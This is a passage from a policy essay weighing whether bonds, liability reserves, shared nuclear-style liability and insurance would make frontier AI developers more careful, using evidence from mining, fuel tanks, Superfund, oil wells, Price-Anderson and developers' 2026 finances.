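A guarantee can also fail because the company itself provides it. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires owners of large ships to show that they can pay for a spill, up to a legal limit. Most use an insurer or another guarantor, but an owner with strong enough finances can rely on those instead. American mining law similarly lets some coal companies promise to restore the land without setting money aside, a practice called self-bonding. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy all had self-bonds when they filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, so their promises were weakest when the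 public might have needed them. DeSmog's *As Fracking Companies Face Bankruptcy, US Regulators Enable Firms to Duck Cleanup* (2019) predicted that shale oil companies would follow the coal industry in using bankruptcy to escape environmental obligations.

A rich AI developer would probably ask for the same privilege, arguing that its balance sheet is a sufficient guarantee. If lawmakers agreed, the rule would add little to what the developer already stood to lose.

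### Two ways of paying for leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into drinking water. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners to show that they can pay for a leak, either by buying $1 million of insurance or by joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds, which typically charged owners about $100 a tank each year, however old or leaky the tank was. A fuel tax covered most of the cost.

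By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. In 2004 one large insurer listed prices from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) show in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* how such prices could change an owner's decision. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks would cut a station's premium by about $3,300 a year, while delaying the replacement by a year would save about $2,700 in financing costs. A privately insured owner would therefore gain about $600 by replacing the tanks at once, while an owner in a state fund would gain about $2,700 by waiting.

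Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal technical standards were becoming stricter, but they fell most in Michigan:

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

The number of leaks per 100 sites fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this prevented about 3,200 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

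About half of the extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout. These stations cut the number of tanks they used by 16 per cent, while similar stations in the other two states barely changed theirs. The other half came from stations that closed. The stations Michigan lost had been much more likely to leak, though it did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois.

The size of the effect depends on the method of comparison. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at 3.5 instead of 2.56. By this measure, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200. The comparison covers only three states, so another change in Michigan around 1995 could also have contributed.

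Owners might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because the penalty was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a site before purchase. An AI developer might find it easier to hide an accident, because there is no soil to test for evidence of it.

Under both systems, someone else paid for most of a leak, and the tank owner typically paid only a deductible of $5,000 to $10,000. The study therefore supports insurance that charges by risk more than it supports retained exposure. It also counts against pooled funds that charge everyone the same. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) adds that insurance can work where fines do not, because small firms can escape a fine by going bankrupt.

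Wyoming now has a state-backed bonding pool to help its independent oil and gas producers meet the higher federal minimums, and other states have asked about copying it, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026). A pool that charged careful and careless producers the same could reduce care, as the fuel-tank funds did. Friedman's plan to make AI developers cover each other's unpaid damages carries the same risk, so the formula for dividing the bill is important.

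### When parent companies stopped paying

The fuel-tank owners were mostly small businesses. Evidence on larger companies comes from the Superfund law of 1980, which makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, even after a site has closed. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average, more than many subsidiaries can pay.

Federal courts used to disagree about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so. In others, it was liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent that has not abused the corporate form now pays only if it operated the polluting site itself, and choosing the subsidiary's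 directors or approving its budget does not count as operating the site.

The ruling reduced parents' exposure in the regions with broad tests and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference to study 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. It compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, across the two kinds of region.

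Plants whose parent companies gained protection released more toxic waste into the ground, by an estimated 5 to 9 per cent. These percentages do not translate directly into pounds of waste, because the study used a logarithmic scale and plants reported no ground pollution in about 85 per cent of observations. The estimate therefore combines plants that started polluting the ground with plants that polluted it more. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional trend is unlikely to explain the result.

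The plants took less care, without producing more goods or hiring more workers. Changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution became about 15 to 17 per cent less common, while cheaper measures such as better record-keeping continued as before. An inspector who looked only at a plant's procedures would have missed the decline. An AI developer could likewise keep publishing safety policies while spending less on carrying them out.

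The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills. The theory of limited assets predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. The increase was also larger where the parent was close to financial distress, or where executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price. These groups of companies also differed in other ways, so comparisons between them are less reliable than the main result.

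This is some of the best evidence that large companies adjust their care to what they stand to lose. But the ruling removed exposure, and adding exposure might not have an equal and opposite effect. The plants that gained protection had also been doing more to prevent pollution before the ruling, so part of the later decline could be a return to normal.

The ARCH Act's test of day-to-day authority resembles the one in *Bestfoods*. Akey and Appel's results suggest that a parent company protected by such a test would spend less on its subsidiary's safety.

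Holding the parent company liable does not solve the problem if the whole group is too poor to pay. The government made Superfund claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

### Moving the danger to a smaller company

A company can also respond to liability by handing its dangerous work to a firm with fewer assets to lose. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studies work that exposes employees to substances that cause disease many years later. The delay gives a company time to move the work into a separate firm, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. The paper links changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a substantial rise in the number of small corporations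 entering risky industries.

That rise does not prove that large companies were avoiding liability, because stricter liability also changes costs and prices throughout an industry, which can attract new firms that are able to pay. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* examined state versions of the Superfund law and found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown. It also found that strict liability made accidental releases of pollution rarer and less severe. This effect appeared only when the analysis allowed for the possibility that a state's pollution record influenced its choice of law.

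Evidence from oil and gas is more direct because researchers can follow each well from owner to owner. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that wells change hands often, and that low-earning wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. After a sale, a well produces about as much as similar wells but is less likely to be plugged. The study covers hundreds of thousands of transfers in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania between 1992 and 2023, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. ProPublica reports that the last and smallest owner usually goes bankrupt and leaves the state with a tiny bond.

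In Texas in 2002, by contrast, production moved from small companies to larger ones. One possible reason is that the bond requirement applies to whoever operates the well, so a financially weak buyer must find the money before it can take over. A rule that applied only to the original owner would encourage that owner to sell.

Companies can achieve something similar without selling anything. A study of chemical companies, described by the Strategic Management Society, found that each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions. This correlation may not be causal, since companies in dirtier businesses may have more reason to add layers.

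An AI developer could license a dangerous model to a start-up, or pay a small contractor to run its riskiest experiments. If the reserve requirement applied only to the developer, these arrangements would move the danger to a company with almost no assets to lose. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the start-up or contractor to hold a reserve of its own, or by keeping the developer liable after the transfer.

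### A handful of very large firms

Texas had thousands of oil producers, and a fifth of them earned less than about $27,000 a year. The state could lose hundreds of them with little effect on its output. Only a few companies train frontier models, so losing even one would change the industry. All of them could easily afford a bond of the size Texas requires.

A much larger requirement might force out the developer with the least financial support, but its exit would improve safety only if it was also among the least careful. In Texas, the companies that took over the wells had better environmental records. The same pattern may not hold in AI, where a cautious developer might struggle to raise money because it releases its models later. The departing company's staff, chips and models would also move elsewhere, perhaps to a less careful rival. The clearest benefit would be fewer developers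 racing each other, which in Gan's model lowers the risk whichever one leaves.

Greater care by firms that stay in business is more likely to carry over to AI developers. Akey and Appel found a change in care at plants owned by large corporate groups, with no insurer setting prices and no sign that plants were closing. Even the richest AI developer, like a subsidiary that cannot pay, could not cover a disaster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Making a wealthy parent liable could therefore strengthen its incentive to spend on safety, but it would not affect a developer that has no parent.

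Plant managers and station owners also knew which precautions to take. A double-walled tank almost never corrodes, and in the early 2000s an owner could buy one for about $3,000 more than a basic tank. Yin and colleagues cite a 2010 government estimate of about 6,300 new fuel-tank leaks a year in the United States, enough for insurers to learn which tanks are dangerous. AI developers have no equally dependable safeguard to buy, and neither they nor their insurers have a long record of disasters to learn from. Exposure might lead developers to spend more on research into safeguards, but the benefit would be slower and less certain.

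Michigan's closures suggest that a large developer could also respond to exposure by giving up its most dangerous projects while staying in business, much as owners there shut the stations most likely to leak. For example, it might keep selling a coding assistant but not let anyone download a model that could help design a virus. It would have to know which of its projects was the most dangerous and expect to pay if that project caused harm.

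## Nuclear power: each operator pays for another's accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes US nuclear reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident, even at a reactor they don't own, and caps what they owe. Friedman's plan to make AI developers cover each other's unpaid damages has a similar structure, and Weil has suggested copying the Act's shared charges. Some writers also think that sharing these costs has led reactor operators to police one another.

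### How the Act works

In the 1950s, power companies feared that one bad accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), explains that the original law required $60 million of private insurance. The government promised another $500 million, and the law capped liability at the total of $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with money from the industry, and by late 1982 the industry was covering the whole amount for large reactors.

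The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the federal safety regulator.) After an accident at a large reactor, the money would come from these sources in turn:

1. The operator's insurer pays the first $500 million. This cover costs about $1.1 million a year on average for a site with one reactor.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the remaining damage equally, up to about $158 million per reactor.
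3. If that is not enough, they owe up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

The industry's liability ends there, at about $16.3 billion. Congress would then decide whether to provide more.

The owner of a single reactor could owe up to $165.9 million for another operator's accident, and the owner of ten could owe up to $1.66 billion. The law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so paying the full amount would take almost seven years.

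If a smaller accident did $5 billion of damage, the insurer would pay $500 million and the reactor owners would share the rest, at about $47 million per reactor. The operator responsible would pay the same $47 million as everyone else, about 1 per cent of the shared bill.

The Act also makes it easier for victims to claim. After a severe release of radiation, they must prove their losses and that the radiation caused them, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. They can claim from the operator even if a supplier was at fault. Under a similar rule for AI, victims would not have to work out whether a developer or its customer was to blame.

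Owners do not have to set aside money for the shared pool in advance, so the scheme depends on their being able to pay after an accident. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the companies they examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year. Above that, smaller owners and those with several reactors might struggle to pay. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, looked at the related problem of reactors owned by limited liability companies.

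### What Three Mile Island cost

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses. They had $140 million available, so other reactor owners paid nothing. No American accident since then has drawn on the shared layer either.

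The clean-up at the site cost far more, about $973 million, and took 12 years. Price-Anderson covers harm to the public, not the cost of cleaning up the site. A reactor operator therefore has a strong reason to avoid a meltdown even if it expects to pay its neighbours little. An AI developer may have no equivalent reason, because a model that has helped someone attack a power grid still works afterwards.

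### Operators who inspect one another

After the accident, a panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up its own safety body. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. INPO sends teams of about 20 people to inspect plants, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. The teams include experts from other power companies and visit each plant about every two years.

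INPO grades the plants and presents the results at a private meeting that chief executives must attend. Executives whose plants perform poorly must explain to the others how they will improve, Claims Journal (2010) reports. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

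*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) presents this system as a model for frontier AI and stresses its links to insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures power companies against damage to their own plants, requires its members to join INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting prices. The separate pool that sells liability insurance sends its own engineers to inspect plants. Trout also describes a company that ignored INPO's warnings until INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

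Taylor and Wolak (2012) write in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that the industry created INPO because it realised one more accident could destroy it. They quote the head of Detroit Edison telling other executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* from the same idea and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

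#### What the operators feared losing

Shared liability under Price-Anderson was much smaller when the industry founded INPO in 1979 than the $10 billion-plus that Oil and Gas Investor credits for INPO's creation. An owner could then owe at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, and Congress did not raise the limit to $63 million until 1988.

Even today's shared charge is small compared with the cost of a shutdown. If electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $1 million a day, so the maximum charge of $165.9 million is less than six months of revenue.

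The expected cost is smaller still. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate a 5 per cent chance over ten years of an accident that damages a reactor core, apparently anywhere in the country. Even if every such accident led to the maximum charge, the expected cost would be about $0.8 million a year per reactor, or less than one day's revenue.

The stronger threat was that the public or the government would turn against nuclear power altogether. Trout himself describes the industry's shared liability as "fragile public trust", and credits peer pressure and the constant threat of stricter regulation as well. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill similarly thought INPO served the industry's own interest, because a whole industry's reputation depends on its worst performers.

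INPO is therefore some evidence that companies monitor one another when they could all lose future profits, but weak evidence that sharing a bill for damages makes them do so. A rule that suspended every AI developer's releases after one developer caused a disaster would resemble the threat to reactor owners more closely than a liability pool would.

### Whether the cap weakens care

Critics argue that the cap on liability makes operators less careful, because they do not pay for damage beyond it. Damage from the worst accidents could well exceed the cap. Operators' own risk studies estimate the off-site economic costs of such accidents at $6 billion to $57 billion, depending on the plant. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $200 billion in damage.

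The cap also works as a subsidy, since owners would otherwise buy more insurance or bear more risk. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated its value by combining the premiums operators paid for the first $160 million of cover with the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then extrapolating to larger losses. They valued the subsidy at $60 million a year per reactor before 1982 and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988.

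In a comment on that paper, Heyes and Liston‐Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The correction reduces the later figure to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million. Heyes (2002) warned in the magazine *Regulation* that neither estimate was reliable, because both assume that insurers know the true risk of a catastrophic accident, and he thought nobody did. He also found little or no hard evidence about the cap's effect on safety, though he expected the cap to reduce care wherever regulators left operators any discretion.

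According to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, Rothwell later concluded that the Act had provided no direct subsidy and protected the public better than ordinary liability would. Without the Act, a company would pay victims only until it went bankrupt.

That is a good argument about compensation, but it does not answer the concern about care. Suppose an operator with one reactor, $500 million of insurance and $5 billion of other assets causes $20 billion of damage:

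| | Victims receive | Operator pays from its own assets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $5.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Price-Anderson | $16.3 billion | $0.17 billion |

Price-Anderson roughly triples what victims receive but cuts the operator's own payment by 97 per cent, so it affects the operator in almost the opposite way to retained exposure.

Trout defends a cap on AI developers' liability, arguing that their assets limit it anyway. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay and require them to insure up to it. He doubts that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would make them more careful, and expects that doing so would mainly reduce AI development.

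Such a scheme relies on insurers to encourage care. Nuclear liability premiums are too low to encourage care on their own, because doubling the average premium for a one-reactor site would cost the operator little more than a day's revenue. Inspections and the threat of losing cover probably matter more.

For contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, the Act instead has the government pay all accident liability. The government can still fine these contractors for breaking safety rules, and their staff can face criminal charges for deliberate violations. An AI law could likewise compensate victims from one source and punish careless developers separately.

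### Why the American record cannot settle the question

American reactors improved after 1979. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum possible output, and by 2010 it produced about 91 per cent. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six. INPO's chief executive gave these figures to the oil spill commission as evidence that self-regulation had helped.

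These improvements are hard to attribute to INPO or to shared liability. The accident frightened every operator at once, regulators tightened their requirements, and the whole industry joined INPO. No group of American reactors went without these changes, so researchers can't compare reactors with and without them, as they could compare Texas oil producers that needed a bond with those that did not yet need one. Taylor and Wolak report that reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s, and output had started rising before INPO existed. Operators also had a commercial reason to keep raising it.

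Meltdowns are so rare that the absence of another since 1979 is little evidence that INPO or anything else reduced the risk. If the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country is 5 per cent per decade, the probability of going 45 years without one is 79 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent per decade, the probability is still 62 per cent, so the record is not enough to tell whether the risk has halved.

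Comparing countries might help, because some rely on governments instead of other operators to pay for large accidents. Under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, private insurance provides at least €700 million. National and international public funds add at least €800 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). But countries also differ in their reactors, regulators and ownership of power companies, so the same problem would remain.

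### Reactor owners and AI developers

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that, of the industries it examines, nuclear power is the closest parallel to frontier AI because both could cause catastrophic harm. The two industries are much less alike in how they compete.

Most reactor operators were local monopolies when they founded INPO. Regulators controlled their revenue, and Taylor and Wolak point out that this limited what operators could gain by taking risks. An operator in Michigan would lose no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to prevent a valve failure. But an AI developer that shows rivals how it tests and controls a new model might also reveal how it built the model or when it plans to release it.

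Rivals could also misuse inspections by giving a competitor a poor grade to delay its release, or by agreeing to grade one another leniently. Independent inspectors would reduce both problems, but they would probably know less about the newest models than the developers' own staff.

AI developers share a reputation to some extent, and Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry. Nuclear operators, however, faced a credible threat of shutdown because other power stations could replace their reactors. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, where firms took great risks before 2008 and escaped the worst consequences because the economy could not do without them. The more businesses and governments depend on AI, the less credible a threat to shut down its developers will be.

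Shared liability would suit AI better than nuclear power in one respect. There are only a few developers, so each would bear a much larger share of the cost than a reactor owner does. Suppose five developers split the cost of a $200 billion disaster equally and could all pay. The $0.8 billion precaution that halves a 2 per cent risk would reduce the expected costs of the developer taking it by only $0.4 billion, so it would not pay for the precaution alone. But the precaution would also save its four rivals an expected $1.6 billion between them, so they would gain by paying for it themselves. They could do so only if they knew that the precaution was missing and trusted the developer to use it. Without that knowledge, equal sharing would lead developers to take less care unless, as in Friedman's simplest version, the responsible developer had to pay first.

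Lawmakers would also have to define an "AI incident", and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over the definition. They would need to decide which developers must join, too. Price-Anderson's shared charges apply only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, so a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing for an accident elsewhere. A threshold based on computing power could similarly exempt a developer that used less of it to build an equally dangerous model.

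## What AI developers stand to lose now, and how they behave

A retention rule would add to what AI developers already stand to lose. In 2025 Trout estimated this by testing whether each leading developer could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most accident insurance any company can buy. Some developers' finances have since changed so much that his results need updating.

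### Who could pay $20 billion

Trout thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion bill would bankrupt Meta or Google's parent company, Alphabet. In mid-2025 each had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google also owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at Anthropic's November 2026 IPO price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That stake would probably lose much of its value in an AI disaster.

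The start-ups looked weaker. Trout thought many would go bankrupt, though Anthropic and OpenAI might survive by raising more money if their investors stayed calm.

Anthropic could now pay a $20 billion bill from its own funds. An amended version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, listed $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so the bill would have taken about 15 per cent. Anthropic then received about $79.4 billion from the public sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and sold another $26 billion of shares privately.

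Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but most of this was an accounting charge. The company had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares, and its recorded liability for the notes grew as the shares rose in value. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. A $20 billion bill would equal five and a half months of such losses, and OpenAI could pay it only with investors' money. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* implies that the company's latest funding round valued it at about $1.25 trillion.

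Trout thought xAI more financially secure than the other start-ups because it had Elon Musk's backing and a supercomputer whose chips were worth roughly $4 billion. But limited liability would protect Musk's personal fortune, so victims would receive money from it only if he chose to contribute. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in a share sale in June 2026. If xAI is a separate subsidiary, victims might have to show that SpaceX was itself responsible to reach that money.

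| Developer | Mid-2025, according to Trout | Late 2026 | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Valued at $60 billion, with revenue of about $2 billion a year | Valued at about $2 trillion, with revenue of $17 billion a quarter | Yes, from cash |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, with revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 | Valued at about $1.25 trillion, with revenue of $10 billion a quarter | Yes, if investors supply the money |
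| xAI | Valued at $80 billion, with revenue of $0.1 billion a year | Part of SpaceX, which was worth $1.77 trillion at its offer price | Yes, if SpaceX has to pay |

Anthropic's September cash and the proceeds of its share sales come to about $237 billion, before subtracting any spending since then. That is just enough to cover the $200 billion disaster in the earlier examples, but it would cover only 1.5 per cent of a disaster as costly as COVID-19.

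Trout and Weil disagree about how much the judgment-proof problem matters, largely because Trout considers a loss that insurers could cover, while Weil is concerned with harms far larger than any developer's liquidation value. Trout too once treated the problem as the industry's main distortion, and writes that his new conclusion surprised him.

### What a valuation is worth to victims

Anthropic sold shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 the next morning. Counting shares promised to employees, the company's value rose from about $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Anthropic received none of that $500 billion. The shares belong to its shareholders, and limited liability protects those shareholders, so anyone the company harmed could not have collected the gain.

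A company with a high valuation can raise money by issuing new shares. At a valuation of $2 trillion, Anthropic could raise $20 billion by selling about 1 per cent of itself. But this works only while investors expect the company to be worth more than it owes. Suppose that after a disaster the business is worth $150 billion and owes victims $200 billion. If investors put in another $20 billion, all of it would go to the victims, and the investors would own shares in a company that was still insolvent.

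Even cash in the bank may not all go to victims. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If it failed, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts. For example, if it had $130 billion left, owed victims $200 billion and faced $300 billion in supplier claims, and all the claims ranked equally, victims would receive $52 billion.

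A rule that reserved $80 billion for victims would raise their share to about $94 billion. The extra money would come from other creditors, as it would under a rule that ranks victims ahead of lenders, so the owners would not stand to lose any more than they do without the rule.

### Whether a reserve would change a chief executive's mind

Some sceptics think liability would add little because a major disaster would already ruin the company that caused it. Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation strengthens this argument. The $0.8 billion precaution in the earlier example is worthwhile for a developer with at least $80 billion to lose, which is only 4 per cent of that valuation. If shareholders expected a disaster to lower the share price by more than 4 per cent, they would want the precaution even if no court could make the company pay.

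Whether the price would fall that far depends on the disaster. If everyone knew which model had killed hundreds of people, its developer might lose its customers and its permission to operate. But if criminals had used several companies' models, or nobody could establish the cause, investors might barely react. Courts would struggle to assign liability then too, so a reserve would add little to what developers stand to lose. A reserve would help most where a developer was clearly responsible but its business could continue largely unaffected.

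Even the owners of a very valuable company have too little to lose to justify the most expensive precautions. Suppose that a long delay would cost a developer $30 billion and reduce the chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 1 percentage point. The delay would save society an expected $160 billion, but it would save the owners of a $2 trillion company at most $20 billion, so they would refuse to wait. Weil's concern still applies to a company this rich, and an $80 billion reserve taken from its existing cash would not change the calculation.

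Trout takes a similar view of reserves. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would barely change course even if their companies had to hold $80 billion in cash. He argues that the theory of limited assets leaves out future profits and everything people care about besides money. Many leaders of AI companies appear to believe that whoever builds the first system to match people at every task will decide humanity's future.

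Developers also stand to make a great deal of money. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic in effect told investors its market could be worth $40 trillion, based on what the world's knowledge workers produce in a year. $80 billion is 0.2 per cent of that.

Anthropic holds well over $80 billion in cash, so its finances now resemble Trout's thought experiment. The important difference is that nothing stops Anthropic from spending the money. Still, if having that much to lose made a developer much more cautious, the change should be visible at Anthropic.

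*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September urging the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business or political pressure.

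Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down on its own. He adds that the company's central plan is to have AI systems do AI research, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails.

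In his promise, Amodei said that the share sale had strengthened Anthropic's finances and therefore its resolve. He did not mention liability. If he is right, money can help a developer resist pressure to hurry, as well as giving it more to lose. OpenAI, which has been cutting prices to win customers while losing more than it earns, is less free to resist that pressure. Having to fund a reserve from its own cash might reduce that freedom further. However, these are only two companies, and they differ in many ways besides their finances.

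### Insurance that stops far short

A ban on insuring the protected assets would change little at present, because developers could not insure much of them anyway.

Insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that US state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim that involved an "actual or alleged" use of AI, so an accusation alone would remove cover. Some insurers have permission to exclude AI but have not yet used it, including AIG, which has no current plans to do so.

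Many companies are still covered by general policies written before insurers worried about AI. Trout found that insurance brokers expected these policies to pay for most of the small accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot inventing a fact. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is unclear. But these policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the ways an AI catastrophe might happen.

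This older cover does little to reward care. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls it "silent" because the policies do not mention AI and insurers have not priced the risk. A careful company therefore pays the same as a careless one. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, however, only one business in five had a mature system for governing AI agents.

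Specialist insurers have begun to offer policies written for AI. Munich Re, for instance, pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. These insurers' limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer, and many of the policies are for businesses that use AI rather than the companies that develop it.

OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks in October 2025. That is 1.5 per cent of the bill in Trout's test, and OpenAI now loses $300 million in less than three days. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

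Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects the largest AI companies to use them for catastrophes too, leaving smaller rivals uninsured or paying very high premiums. Unless the captive buys reinsurance, the loss stays within the corporate group, so a captive is closer to retained exposure than to ordinary insurance. But the group usually decides how much money to put into the captive beyond the legal minimum.

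The largest developers already bear nearly all of any big loss, up to the value of what they own. A ban on insurance could matter more by 2030. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think insurers will be able to offer policies worth billions of dollars by then if they share accident data and agree on safety standards. A ban might then also shut out insurers who had learned to tell careful developers from careless ones.

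#### Contracts that pass the loss to customers

Developers use contracts to limit their liability to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. If a business paid OpenAI $2 million in a year and a faulty AI agent cost it $50 million, it could recover at most $2 million under those terms. The main developers make an exception for copyright, promising to protect customers against copyright claims.

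The liability limits in a developer's customer contracts do not bind people who never signed them, so a developer may owe more to an injured stranger than to a paying customer with the same loss. So far, though, only authors and publishers have collected large sums from AI developers.

### What lawsuits have changed

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not cover the full amount, and Allen reports that the company paid from its own balance sheet. This is the best example so far of a frontier developer losing a large sum of its own money over a legal claim.

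The payment equalled 60 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025. A year later, the company took in the same amount of revenue in about eight days. A reserve fixed in dollars would shrink just as quickly relative to revenue, and so lose its effect.

The settlement gives developers a strong reason to buy or license books instead of copying pirated ones, and any such change would be traceable to liability. It gives them no reason to test models for dangerous behaviour, because the claims were about how Anthropic obtained its data. Copyright owners could also point to particular books and show that the company had copied them, an advantage that victims of an AI accident may lack.

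Lawsuits over suicide concern harm closer to the kind a retention rule is meant to prevent. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the following month. The timing suggests the lawsuit influenced that decision, but the lawsuit also brought intense publicity, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children that September. A coalition of state attorneys general began a wider investigation of OpenAI in June 2026.

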